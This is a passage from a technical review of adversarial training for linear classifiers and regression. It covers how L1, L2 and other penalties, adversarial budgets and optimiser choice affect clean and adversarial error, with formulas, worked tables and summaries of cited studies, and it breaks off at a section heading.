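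*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that estimators which fit the training data too closely cannot reach the best possible rate for adversarial error. Its numerical results suggest that the best time to stop gradient descent for adversarial error is well before the clean error reaches its minimum.

Wrong labels can have a similar effect. Donhauser and colleagues flipped a fraction of the training labels and trained without a penalty. When they flipped only a few, a classifier could still fit all the attacked examples, and training led to the robust maximum-margin classifier. Once they had flipped enough that no classifier could fit all the examples, the training loss stayed above zero and the adversarial error fell below that of the classifier trained on correct labels. They do not recommend corrupting labels, because the best ridge penalty still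 gave a lower error at every noise level they tried.

A positive λ still beats λ tending to zero when the training perturbations add no label noise. At ε_train = 0.1, an unrestricted attack pushes about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary. These inputs keep their original labels, which are now wrong under the true rule, so they act as label noise. Fitting this noise could have explained why the weak-penalty classifier does badly, so Donhauser and colleagues also trained with consistent perturbations, which leave the first coordinate unchanged and remove the noise completely. The adversarial errors were about the same as with the unrestricted attack.

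With d = 500 and λ tending to zero, unrestricted training perturbations gave a lower adversarial error than consistent ones at large budgets. With 1,000 examples, the training loss shows why. It stopped reaching zero once ε_train passed the separability threshold, beyond which unrestricted perturbations make a perfect fit impossible. Consistent perturbations never prevent a perfect fit in a noiseless problem, because the true rule still classifies every perturbed example correctly.

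### Ridge regression as a solvable case

The equations for classification have to be solved by computer, but Donhauser and colleagues also derive a formula for ridge regression that can be evaluated by hand. The task is to predict the number w⋆·x instead of its sign, where w⋆ has an L2 norm of 1 and the inputs are Gaussian as before. Training minimises the average squared error on clean inputs plus λ‖w‖₂². The clean risk is the average squared error on new inputs, and the adversarial risk is the average squared error after each new input receives the worst consistent perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε. Always predicting zero gives a risk of 1.

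Split the trained weights into a part along w⋆ and a perpendicular part. A consistent attack cannot use the first part. It can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the second, and it does so in whichever direction increases the existing error. If R is the clean risk and P is the squared length of the perpendicular part, averaging over Gaussian inputs gives

adversarial risk = R + ε²P + √(8ε²PR/π).

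In the proportional limit, R and P converge to fixed functions of λ, d/n and the noise level. With twice as many coordinates as examples and no noise, they simplify to

R = [1 + (1 + 3λ)/s]/4 and P = R − [(1 − λ + s)/4]², where s = √(1 + 6λ + λ²).

The table shows the results for ε = 0.4. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between the trained and true weights.

| λ | Clean risk | Adversarial risk | Length along w⋆ | Perpendicular length | Overlap |
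|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.766 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.747 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.756 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.780 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The clean risk is lowest without a penalty, while the adversarial risk is lowest near λ = 0.2. For small λ, the clean risk rises by only about λ², but P falls by about λ/2. So for any ε above zero, some positive λ lowers the adversarial risk. In this example, the reduction is less than 3%, and it disappears once λ exceeds about 0.7. Donhauser and colleagues find that the best λ increases with d/n.

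The penalty helps much more when the training data are noisy. With a noise variance of 0.2, the same theorem gives an adversarial risk of 1.13 at λ = 0 and 0.86 at λ = 1.2, which is close to the best value. The clean risk is lowest at λ = 0.4, where the adversarial risk is 0.90. Tuning the penalty on clean data would therefore give too small a λ, which agrees with the advice to stop gradient descent before the clean optimum.

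But the regression result does not carry over directly to classification. The overlap in the table falls as λ rises, so the penalty slightly worsens the direction of the weights. The adversarial risk improves only because the penalty shortens the weight vector, which limits how far an attack can move the prediction. Shortening the weights does not change a classifier's decisions, so the gain in the classification experiment comes from a better direction. If we used the signs of the regression predictions as labels, a larger λ would slightly raise both the clean and the adversarial error.

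### When the penalty does not help

For attacks limited in Euclidean length, Donhauser and colleagues found that a stronger L2 penalty had almost no benefit in classification. When they trained on 1,000 examples with a perturbation budget of 0.5, even the best λ barely changed the clean or adversarial error. The dual norm for these attacks is the L2 norm, so an attack reduces the margin by the same amount for all weight vectors of a given length. Adversarial training therefore does not favour sparse weights, and the weights it learns point in nearly the same direction as those from clean training.

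The L2 penalty did not help clean training (ε_train = 0) either. With more coordinates than examples, the adversarial error at ε = 0.1 was as high as it could be at every λ. Clean training with an L2 penalty gives dense weights at any λ. For 8,000 coordinates, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 0.8√8000 = 71, so a perturbation of size 0.1 can flip the predicted label of any input whose score lies within 7 standard deviations of zero, which is practically every input.

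Donhauser and colleagues chose a sparse true rule because adversarial training against l-infinity attacks favours sparse weights. Dense rules are a different matter. Suppose that all 8,000 true weights have the same size. Each coordinate of the average example then contains a signal of only 0.009, compared with sampling noise of 0.03 and a threshold of 0.1. Soft thresholding discards nearly all the signal, and the few coordinates that survive do so mostly by chance. With ε_train = 0.1, a very strong penalty gives a clean error of 49%. (In the regression problem, by contrast, the result is the same for sparse and dense rules, because neither the inputs nor the Euclidean attack favours any direction.)

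Ample data can also remove the benefit. In noiseless regression with more examples than coordinates, training without a penalty recovers w⋆ exactly. Both risks are then zero, and any positive λ increases them.

In classification, a very large λ is harmful when the average example points far from the best weight direction. Consider two Gaussian classes with two independent coordinates. The first coordinate has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the second has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 4. With plenty of data and ε = ε_train = 0.3, a very strong penalty gives weights proportional to (0.7, 1.7), which rely mainly on the noisy second coordinate and have an adversarial error of 31%. Using only the first coordinate gives an adversarial error of 0.02%. Training with a weak penalty can find weights about as good, because the loss then heavily penalises the many examples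 misclassified by relying on the noisy coordinate.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy training data perfectly and still perform well on new data. This is compatible with the findings of Donhauser and colleagues, who compare a perfect fit with the best penalised classifier, because a classifier can have a low adversarial error without a penalty and a lower one with it.

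## Which norm should be penalised, and does the answer depend on the budget?

An l-infinity attack with budget ε lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, which suggests an L1 penalty. Generalisation bounds support that choice when a classifier with concentrated weights fits the data. But in exact calculations for scarce Gaussian data with many relevant coordinates, the best penalty is close to L2 at small budgets and moves smoothly towards L1 as the budget grows.

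### Bounds for any kind of attack

Suppose the attacker may use any perturbation whose L_a norm is at most ε, and training may choose any weights whose L_p norm is at most W. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri prove that the attack adds at most

(εW / 2√n) × max(1, d^(1 − 1/a − 1/p))

to the Rademacher complexity. They also prove that the complexity under attack is at least this amount divided by √2, so a cleverer proof could not remove the power of d.

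The factor max(1, d^(1 − 1/a − 1/p)) is the largest dual norm a weight vector can have when its L_p norm is 1. For an attack limited in the L_a norm, the dual norm is the L_b norm, where 1/a + 1/b = 1. If p is at most b, the L_b norm of a vector never exceeds its L_p norm, and the two are equal when only one weight is nonzero. If p is larger than b, the worst case is a vector of equal weights, whose L_b norm is d^(1/b − 1/p) times its L_p norm. The table gives the factor for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

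| Attack limited in | L1 penalty | L2 penalty | L3 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest change in any coordinate (l-infinity) | 1 | 28 | 85 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| total absolute change | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dimension drops out when 1/a + 1/p is at least 1, that is, when p is at most b. Only the L1 norm meets this condition against an l-infinity attack, but every norm from L1 to L2 meets it against a Euclidean attack. At the same W, a smaller p allows fewer classifiers, so the dual norm (p = b) is the least restrictive choice that avoids dependence on the dimension. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri suggest penalising it.

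### The true rule changes the comparison

As noted earlier, the W needed to fit the data depends on the norm. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, deal with this by setting W to the norm of the true rule's weights w⋆. They assume that the true rule labels every input correctly even under attack. Some classifier within the limit then fits all the attacked training data, and the bound on the gap becomes a bound on the adversarial error itself. For l-infinity attacks, apart from a constant factor and the usual confidence term, the bounds are

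L1: ‖w⋆‖₁ × [√(2 ln 2d) × (largest coordinate of any input) + ε] / √n

L2: ‖w⋆‖₂ × [(largest Euclidean length of any input) + ε√d] / √n.

The next table gives their values for d = 512, before dividing by √n. "Dense" means all 512 entries have size 1, and "sparse" means only four do.

| True weights | Inputs | L1 bound | L2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | 1906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| sparse | dense | 15 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
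| dense | sparse | 1906 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |
| sparse | sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |

Most of these numbers are far too large to guarantee anything at realistic sample sizes, so only the comparison between the columns is useful. With sparse true weights and dense inputs, L1 has the smaller bound at every budget. When both are sparse, L2 has the smaller bound without an attack, but L1 does once ε exceeds about 0.26. When the true weights are dense, the attack raises both bounds by the same amount, so L2 keeps the smaller bound.

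An L1 penalty helps against l-infinity attacks even if the true weights are dense. The upper bounds suggest that it should not, but upper bounds can rank two methods in the wrong order, as they do here.

### How the settings determine the error

Vilucchio and colleagues calculate the error itself, in the proportional limit. Their inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and the labels come from a linear rule, with or without noise. The true weights are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the signal is spread over a fixed share of the coordinates, unlike in Donhauser and colleagues' experiment, where a single coordinate out of 8,000 determined the label.

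Training minimises the sum of the logistic losses under attack plus

λ × (|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + … + |w_d|^p).

The penalty's order p is 1 for L1 and 2 for L2, but it can also be between 1 and 2 or above 2. Budgets are in rescaled units. Vilucchio and colleagues' paper on consistent attacks gives the conversion, which is division by √d for l-infinity attacks. A budget of 0.2 with d = 1,000 therefore lets the attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.0063 standard deviations.

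Three summary statistics of the trained weights determine the errors: their product with the true weights, their L2 norm and their dual norm, which is the L1 norm here. Since scaling the weights changes no prediction, only two combinations matter for a given true rule. One is the overlap c with the true weights. The other is the spread, ‖w‖₁/(√d‖w‖₂), which is 1 for equal weights, about 0.8 for weights that look like Gaussian noise, and close to 0 when a few weights dominate. Multiplying the spread by the rescaled budget gives the attacker's reach T. The clean and boundary errors then follow from the single-cloud formulas for a fixed classifier. (Label noise lowers the effective overlap.)

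To find the three statistics, Vilucchio and colleagues solve eight equations for eight unknown numbers. The equations look forbidding, but for l-infinity attacks they amount to a simple recipe for each trained weight. Take the true weight w⋆_j, multiply it by a signal strength A, and add Gaussian noise of size B:

u_j = A w⋆_j + B × (a standard Gaussian number).

Then apply soft thresholding to u_j, with a threshold that depends on the penalty:

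L2 penalty: threshold = αεs, then divide the result by V + 2λ

L1 penalty: threshold = αεs + λ, then divide the result by V.

Here s is the average steepness of the loss at the attacked training margins, and V is another number shared by all coordinates. The recipe describes the statistical behaviour of the weights in the limit, not how a training algorithm finds them.

Half of the equations give A, B, V and the attack's threshold as functions of the loss and the sample ratio α = n/d. The other half use the recipe to compute the three summary statistics, along with an auxiliary number that measures how far fitting a training example moves its own margin. Each half depends on the other's results, so Vilucchio and colleagues start from a random guess and alternate between them until no number changes by more than 0.00001. They repeat this for different values of λ to find the best one.

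In the recipe, an L2 penalty divides all the weights by the same number, so it can change their direction only through the influence of each training example. An L1 penalty also adds λ to the threshold, which removes small weights directly.

Adversarial training applies its own threshold, but when data are scarce this threshold is small compared with the noise. The threshold is αεs, where s is the average steepness, and the noise is B, which is √α times the root mean square steepness. Since the root mean square is never less than the average, the ratio of the threshold to the noise is at most ε√α. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is less than a tenth of the noise, so nearly all the noisy weights remain nonzero unless an L1 penalty removes them.

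### The best penalty changes with the budget

Vilucchio and colleagues compare the adversarial errors under L1 and L2 penalties for l-infinity attacks, with the best λ for each, over a range of budgets and sample ratios. L1 does better where the budget is large and data are scarce. The plotted differences range from roughly 4 percentage points in favour of L2 to roughly 10 in favour of L1.

They also vary the order p from 1 to 3 at α = 1, for budgets from 0.01 to 0.6, again with the best λ. The best order moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grows, so at intermediate budgets an order between 1 and 2 beats both the L1 and L2 penalties. Such a penalty shrinks small weights proportionally more than large ones, but unlike an L1 penalty, it does not add to the threshold that sets weights to exactly zero.

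A calculation based on the recipe shows why the budget matters. Suppose the true weights are Gaussian and the unthresholded weights u_j have an overlap of 0.5 with them. The average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, has this overlap at α = 0.52. The table gives the errors after soft thresholding, with the threshold in standard deviations of u_j.

| Threshold | Overlap | Spread | Clean error | Adversarial error, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.6 |
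|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 33.3% | 36.6% | 43.3% | 53.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 34.2% | 36.7% | 41.7% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 36.6% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 43.2% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 47.0% |

Thresholding discards real signal along with noise, so the overlap falls and the clean error rises. But the spread falls faster than the overlap. A threshold of 0.5 reduces the overlap by 5% and the spread by 23%. At ε = 0.1 the smaller spread does not make up for the lost signal, but at ε = 0.6 the attacker's reach affects the error so much that discarding 95% of the weights gives the lowest error in the column.

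With a strong L2 penalty, adversarial training would give thresholds of about 0.06, 0.19 and 0.38 at the three budgets. At the two larger budgets, these are well below the best values, and an L1 penalty can make up the difference. However, the calculation ignores a disadvantage of L1: a low threshold requires a small λ, which also lets the weights grow until the hardest examples dominate training. An L2 penalty can keep the weights small without raising the threshold, which is an advantage at small budgets.

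### The gain is in the boundary error

In the scarce-data calculations, the L1 penalty's advantage comes from its lower boundary error. At ε = 0.2, Vilucchio and colleagues compare penalties of order 1, 2 and 3, each with its best λ, and simulate training with d = 1,000 on ten datasets for each setting. As α tends to zero, the boundary error vanishes only under the L1 penalty.

They explain this by fitting power laws to the summary statistics at ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.001. With ten times fewer examples, the attacker's reach shrinks by a factor of about 3 under the L1 penalty but does not change under L2. The overlap with the true rule falls by a factor of about 8 under L1 and only 3 under L2. The L1 classifier therefore approaches a clean error of 50% sooner as the number of examples falls, and it has the lower adversarial error only because its boundary error also falls.

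For very small α, the L1 penalty has only a modest advantage over the L2 penalty. Under an L2 penalty, the weights become almost pure noise with a spread of 0.8, and the adversarial error tends to Φ(0.8ε), or 56% at ε = 0.2. Under an L1 penalty, it tends to 50%. When the classes are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer also has an error of 50% at any budget. The results at α = 1 are of more practical interest because the adversarial errors in that comparison start at around 25%.

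Vilucchio and colleagues also tested the penalties on MNIST images of 0s and 1s, with budgets of 1 and 2. These must be rescaled units, since a change of 1 could turn any pixel from black to white, and they correspond to about 0.036 and 0.071 per pixel. L1 was again the best penalty, but all the errors were around 1% or less, and with 1,000 test images, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is a single image. The experiment also used λ = 0.001 for every penalty instead of the best value for each, so it only weakly supports the theory.

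### Is it the dual norm, or sparsity?

An L1 penalty used against an l-infinity attack both penalises the dual norm and sets weights to zero, and either property could explain its success. Telling them apart requires attacks whose dual norm does not favour sparse weights.

Vilucchio and colleagues provide two such cases. For an attack limited in the L1.5 norm, the dual norm is L3, which favours even weights. At α = 0.1, the best order of the penalty moves towards 3 as the budget grows. For a Euclidean attack, it moves towards 2. If sparsity explained the gain, the best order should have fallen towards 1 in both cases.

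The other case is a weighted Euclidean attack, whose norm counts squared changes in one half of the coordinates 2.5 times as heavily as those in the other half. The dual norm reverses this, counting squared classifier weights 2.5 times as heavily on the coordinates where the attack norm counts changes less. Penalising the dual norm gave a lower adversarial error than a plain L2 penalty or one with the opposite weighting, and its advantage grew as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.3. None of the three penalties sets classifier weights to zero. In a further test with a factor of five instead of 2.5, the error fell steadily as the penalty's weighting moved from that of the attack norm to that of the dual norm.

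Sparsity can still matter by itself. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) studies linear regression under Euclidean attacks, for which the dual norm is L2, when the number of coordinates grows much faster than the number of examples. Without a penalty, gradient descent from zero weights drives the training loss under attack to zero, but the adversarial risk ends up no better than that of always predicting zero. In a simulation with 20 examples, 1,000 coordinates and ten nonzero true coefficients, the training loss fell to near zero while the test loss levelled off well above it.

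If the true coefficients are sparse enough, adding an L1 penalty makes the adversarial risk converge to the lowest achievable value. Xing and colleagues prove this for uncorrelated inputs and budgets small enough that always predicting zero is not the best policy. The penalty must shrink as the sample grows, but no faster than √(k ln d / n), where k is the number of nonzero coefficients. It must be large enough to suppress thousands of noisy coefficients but small enough to keep the k nonzero ones.

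The L1 penalty helps in this problem because it matches the true rule, not the attack. Xing and colleagues find that fitting the training data perfectly fails in the same way under l-infinity attacks with budgets of order 1/√d. Their evidence that an L1 penalty helps against l-infinity attacks comes from neural networks, where the penalty raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.3% to 54.3% at a budget of 8/255.

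When the attack is bounded in the l-infinity norm and the true weights are sparse, both sparsity and the dual-norm argument favour an L1 penalty. If the weights are dense, only the dual-norm argument favours it, and that argument matters more as the budget grows.

### The training algorithm can act as a penalty

Even without an explicit penalty, the algorithm used for training favours some weight vectors over others. Gradient descent favours a small L2 norm, as the robust maximum-margin classifier showed. Tsilivis and colleagues extend this result to steepest descent, a family of algorithms that differ in how they measure the size of a step. At each step, the algorithm picks the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of a given size:

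- With size measured in the L2 norm, this is gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its slope.
- With the L1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope.
- With the l-infinity norm, it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove that steepest descent in the L_p norm approaches the largest possible worst-case margin for a given L_p norm, provided some classifier fits all the attacked training data. The theorem covers the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. Coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in the L1 norm, therefore favours a small L1 norm, much as a very weak L1 penalty would.

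Suppose the only training example is (1, 0.8), with label +1, and ε_train = 0.3. Gradient descent approaches the direction of the soft-thresholded example, (0.7, 0.5). Coordinate descent approaches the direction (1, 0), because the first coordinate adds the most worst-case margin per unit of weight. Gradient descent also approaches (1, 0) if ε_train is at least 0.8 but less than 1. Separation is impossible once ε_train reaches 1.

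The pattern is similar for larger training sets. Under l-infinity attacks, gradient descent in effect minimises the L2 norm plus a multiple of the L1 norm, and this multiple grows with the budget. At the largest budget at which the data remain separable, every algorithm in the family reaches the same maximum margin, so the choice of algorithm no longer matters.

This seems to conflict with Vilucchio and colleagues' finding that the choice of norm matters more as the budget grows. But the budgets they test with scarce data are far below the largest one at which the data remain separable. At α = 0.1, a standard estimate for Gaussian inputs puts that limit above 2.1 in rescaled units, whereas their l-infinity comparisons stop at about 0.5. The norm's influence can grow over the range they test and fade at larger budgets.

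Changing how a linear classifier's weights are parameterised can have the same effect as changing the training algorithm. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as a difference of two squares, w_j = a_j² − b_j², and trains a_j and b_j by gradient descent. It can represent the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model. For a given w_j, the smallest possible value of a_j² + b_j² is |w_j|, reached when one of the two numbers has size √|w_j| and the other is zero. Favouring a small L2 norm of the new parameters therefore favours a small L1 norm of the weights. The proof for this case guarantees only that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the minimum, which may not be the minimum itself.

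### Experiments with sparse and dense data

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data with 512 coordinates. They drew sparse and dense versions of both the true weights and the inputs, and trained with gradient descent, coordinate descent and a diagonal network. For each training set, they first estimated the largest separable budget, then trained and tested at a fraction of it. All three methods stopped at the same training loss, unless they ran out of steps. Accuracy on the attacked training data was at or near 100% in every run, so the gap they report is nearly equal to the adversarial error.

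With four nonzero true weights on average and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network beat gradient descent even without an attack. Their lead was wider at a quarter of the largest separable budget, and the bounds predict both results.

With dense true weights and dense inputs, the three methods had similar errors when there was no attack. Under attack, the two methods that favour a small L1 norm beat gradient descent by more than 20 percentage points when there were few training examples. The bounds had predicted no such advantage, but it agrees with the exact theory, in which small L1 norms reduce the boundary error even though the signal is dense.

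In the dense case at half the largest separable budget, coordinate descent had lower adversarial error than gradient descent but higher clean error. Its advantage under attack, averaged over training sets of 64 to 1,024 examples, grew as ε rose from zero to a quarter of the maximum, then shrank at larger budgets as the two methods converged on the same classifier.

Which norm an optimiser favours depends on how the parameters enter the model, so these results do not give a rule for choosing a neural network's optimiser. On MNIST 2s and 7s, sign descent beat gradient descent by about 4 points at ε = 0.2 in a network with one hidden layer, but gradient descent did better in convolutional networks.

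### When an L1 penalty is the wrong choice

Dense true weights combined with sparse inputs can rule out an L1 penalty, though dense true weights alone do not. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments, coordinate descent failed to beat gradient descent when nearly all the true weights were nonzero and each input had only a few nonzero coordinates. Their bounds also support this conclusion.

A classifier with few nonzero weights can use little of the information in a sparse input. If 95% of its weights are zero and an input has four nonzero coordinates at random positions, all four have zero weight about 81% of the time. The score is then zero and the prediction is a guess. Text represented by the presence or absence of words is sparse in this way, because a message contains only a small part of the vocabulary.

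The exact theory shows that L2 is the safer choice at small budgets when the signal is dense. Whether a budget is small depends on the dimension. With 10,000 coordinates of standard deviation 1, a rescaled budget of 0.6 is only 0.006 per coordinate, but it may still be large enough to favour L1.

Tuning matters more for L1 than for L2. At α = 0.1, an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5 sets the threshold at about three standard deviations of u_j and leaves roughly 0.2% of the weights nonzero. An L2 penalty of the same strength does not raise the threshold. In the table above, a threshold of 2 raises the adversarial error at ε = 0.1 from 36.6% to 43.8%, so a badly tuned L1 penalty can raise the error by more than choosing the better norm can lower it. Xing and colleagues also warn that in dense, low-dimensional regression, an L1 penalty improves on training without one only if λ is carefully tuned.

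Too small a λ matters less when the training data are separable, because the type of penalty still determines which of the many classifiers that fit the data is selected. With λ fixed at 0.0001 and α = 0.1, Vilucchio and colleagues found that the best norm order shifted towards 1, as it did when they used the best λ.

In practice, one would therefore choose the penalty's order p together with λ by comparing adversarial errors on validation data at the budget of interest. Trying p = 1, 1.5 and 2 would cover most of the range over which the best order varied. If one tuned λ for only one of the penalties, or tuned it for clean accuracy, the comparison could easily favour the wrong norm.

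## Can training on perturbed inputs take the place of a penalty?

Training on perturbed inputs can only partly take the place of a penalty. Adversarial training and an L1 penalty both discourage a large ‖w‖₁, but adversarial training puts ε_train‖w‖₁ inside the loss of every example, while the penalty adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average loss. For some losses and some attackers, the two methods have the same solution. In general, adversarial training acts like a penalty whose strength depends on how well the classifier fits the training data.

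### Inside the loss or outside it

The table shows how much adversarial training and an L1 penalty each add to the logistic loss of a single example when ‖w‖₁ = 5 and ε_train = λ = 0.1.

| Clean margin | Clean loss | Added by the attack | Added by the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.497 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.281 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.5 |

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that once a classifier makes confident, correct predictions, the attack term nearly vanishes, while the L1 penalty keeps shrinking the weights. They therefore regarded the L1 penalty as the more pessimistic of the two. They also warned that the attack term stays near its full size when a classifier fits its training data badly, and that adversarial training then makes the fit worse. In their neural networks for MNIST, adversarial training worked well with a perturbation size of 0.25,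 but an L1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left more than 5% of the training images misclassified.

The penalty pulls each nonzero weight towards zero with strength λ. Adversarial training does so with strength ε_train times the average steepness of the loss. For the logistic loss, the steepness at an attacked margin of m is 1/(1 + e^m). It is 0.62 in the table's second row, where the attacked margin is −0.5, and 0.011 in the third row, where the attacked margin is 4.5.

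For the exponential loss, e^(−margin), the matching λ has a simple formula. The attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, e^(ε_train‖w‖₁), so adversarial training minimises

ln(average clean loss) + ε_train‖w‖₁.

If the minimum exists, it also minimises the average clean loss plus λ‖w‖₁, with λ equal to ε_train times the average clean loss at the solution. Li and colleagues proved this equivalence for data that no linear classifier can fit under attack. It doesn't save any work, because finding the matching λ requires solving the adversarial problem. If a linear classifier can fit the attacked data, the average loss and the matching λ both tend to zero, so the optimiser's bias determines the direction of the weights.

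### An attacker with one budget for the whole training set

An exact equivalence also holds for support vector machines, which minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), usually with an L2 penalty. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved it in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009). Their attacker has a single budget C to divide among the n training examples. For l-infinity perturbations, the condition is

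‖δ₁‖∞ + ‖δ₂‖∞ + … + ‖δ_n‖∞ ≤ C,

where δᵢ is the change to example i. If no linear classifier labels the whole training set correctly, then for every w

largest total hinge loss under attack = total clean hinge loss + C‖w‖₁.

The proof starts from the fact that perturbing one example by c lowers its margin by at most c‖w‖₁. The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so an attacker with a total budget of C can add at most C‖w‖₁ to the loss. Since the data are not separable, at least one example has a margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss is on the sloping part, so the attacker can add exactly C‖w‖₁ by using all of C on that example. Any other penalty in the objective, such as an L2 term, is the same on both sides.

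Adversarial training instead gives each example its own budget, which the attacker can't transfer. Suppose two examples have margins of −0.5 and 3, so their hinge losses are 1.5 and 0, and the whole budget can lower the margins by a total of 1. An attacker with a shared budget uses it all on the first example and raises the total loss to 2.5. If each example has half the budget, the first loss rises to 2 and the second stays at 0, because a margin of 2.5 still has no hinge loss.

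A shared budget of C = nε_train allows every attack that separate budgets of ε_train per example allow, as well as others. So when the hinge loss is averaged over the examples, the penalised objective with λ = ε_train is never lower than the adversarial training objective. The two objectives are equal when every clean margin is at most 1, as happens when a strong L2 penalty keeps the weights small.

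### A penalty that adjusts to the noise

In linear regression, y is a number and the error on an example is r = y − w·x. The worst attack pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the squared loss becomes (|r| + ε_train‖w‖)², where ‖w‖ is the dual norm. Averaging over the examples gives

average r² + 2ε_train‖w‖ × (average |r|) + ε_train²‖w‖².

The middle term is a penalty on the norm with a strength proportional to the average error. For l-infinity attacks it resembles the lasso, which is least squares with an L1 penalty. The best λ for the lasso grows with the noise in y, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the penalty grows with the noise automatically because the average error does. *Regularization Properties of Adversarially-Trained Linear Regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) found that a good ε_train does not depend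 on the noise level, and that with more coordinates than examples, a small enough ε_train gives the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to kernel methods, which apply a linear model to a large, possibly infinite, set of features computed from the input. The attacker perturbs these features instead of the input. The worst-case loss then has the same form as above, and with a suitable budget it is an upper bound on the loss under input perturbations. For a fitted function f with norm ‖f‖, this worst-case loss is (|y − f(x)| + ε_train‖f‖)², whereas kernel ridge regression minimises the average of (y − f(x))² plus λ‖f‖².

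When ε_train is proportional to 1/√n, their bound on the average squared distance between the fitted and true functions at the training inputs is of order σR/√n, where σ is the noise level and R is the norm of the true function. Choosing ε_train this way doesn't require knowing σ or R. In their experiments, this default often did about as well as kernel ridge regression with λ chosen by cross-validation.

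Their algorithm makes the link to ridge regression explicit. It repeatedly solves a weighted ridge regression and then recalculates the weight of each example and the penalty from the latest fit. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the updates are

weight of example i = 1 + ε_train‖f‖/|rᵢ|

λ = ε_train² + ε_train × (average |r|)/‖f‖.

In regression, as in classification, adversarial training penalises less as the fit improves. But in regression it gives more weight to the examples that the function already fits closely, whereas training a classifier gives the least weight to examples classified correctly by a wide margin.

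Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, tracks the strength of this implicit penalty during training. The setting is linear regression with Gaussian inputs and Euclidean attacks, trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fresh example at each step. In high dimensions, the average step is the same as in ridge regression with

λ = (ε_train² + 0.80ε_train/q) / (1 + 0.80ε_train q),

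where q is the L2 norm of the weights divided by the root mean square error on clean inputs, and 0.80 stands for √(2/π). The learning rate is also multiplied by 1 + 0.80ε_train q. When errors are large compared with the weights, the implicit penalty is strong. As q rises, the penalty weakens and the steps lengthen. If q settles, the weights approach the ridge solution for the final λ, which multiplies the true weight in a direction of input variance v by v/(v + λ).

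Suppose the true weights have length 1, the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and ε_train = 0.1. For a small learning rate, solving for the final λ gives 0 without noise, 0.045 when the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and 0.091 when it has standard deviation 1. Without noise, adversarial training recovers the true weights exactly for any ε_train below 0.80, whereas ridge regression shrinks them at any positive λ.

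This adjustment makes the learning rate harder to choose. In noiseless least squares, a small enough constant rate brings the weights steadily closer to the optimal weights. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this under adversarial training, because the largest rate that does so shrinks to zero near the optimum.

Part of the benefit does not carry over to classification, because shortening the weights does not change any predictions there. Sabelli's final λ only shortens the weights if all input directions have the same variance, but if the variances differ, it also turns the weights away from the low-variance directions.

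### Tuning λ does not make ε_train redundant

Tanner and colleagues tested the equivalence for classifiers, using Euclidean attacks and data from a single Gaussian cloud in which all coordinates were alike. For each ε_train and each ratio of examples to dimensions, they chose the L2 penalty strength λ that gave the lowest clean error. The clean error still depended on ε_train, so no choice of λ could cancel the effect of the training attack. With this kind of data, the effect disappears when examples are plentiful. Because they tuned λ only for clean error, the test does not show how much a penalty tuned for adversarial error could have reduced the difference.

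For small ε_train, they approximate adversarial training by clean training with two added terms, one proportional to the norm of the weights and one to its square. An l-infinity version follows from expanding the logistic loss around the clean margin:

average clean loss + ε_train × (average steepness) × ‖w‖₁ + ½ε_train² × (average curvature) × ‖w‖₁².

At a margin of zero, the steepness is ½ and the curvature, the rate at which the steepness changes, is ¼. With ε_train‖w‖₁ = 0.5, the two terms add up to 0.281, which matches the exact increase in the table above to three decimals. Both averages change as the weights change, so the formula describes an ordinary penalty only if we hold the averages fixed at their final values.

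In Tanner and colleagues' Euclidean version, clean training with the two terms gave learning curves of roughly the right shape but was less numerically stable. The norm term is the L2 norm, not its square as in ridge. Unlike an L1 penalty, it does not favour setting individual weights to zero.

### Should ε_train match the attacker's budget?

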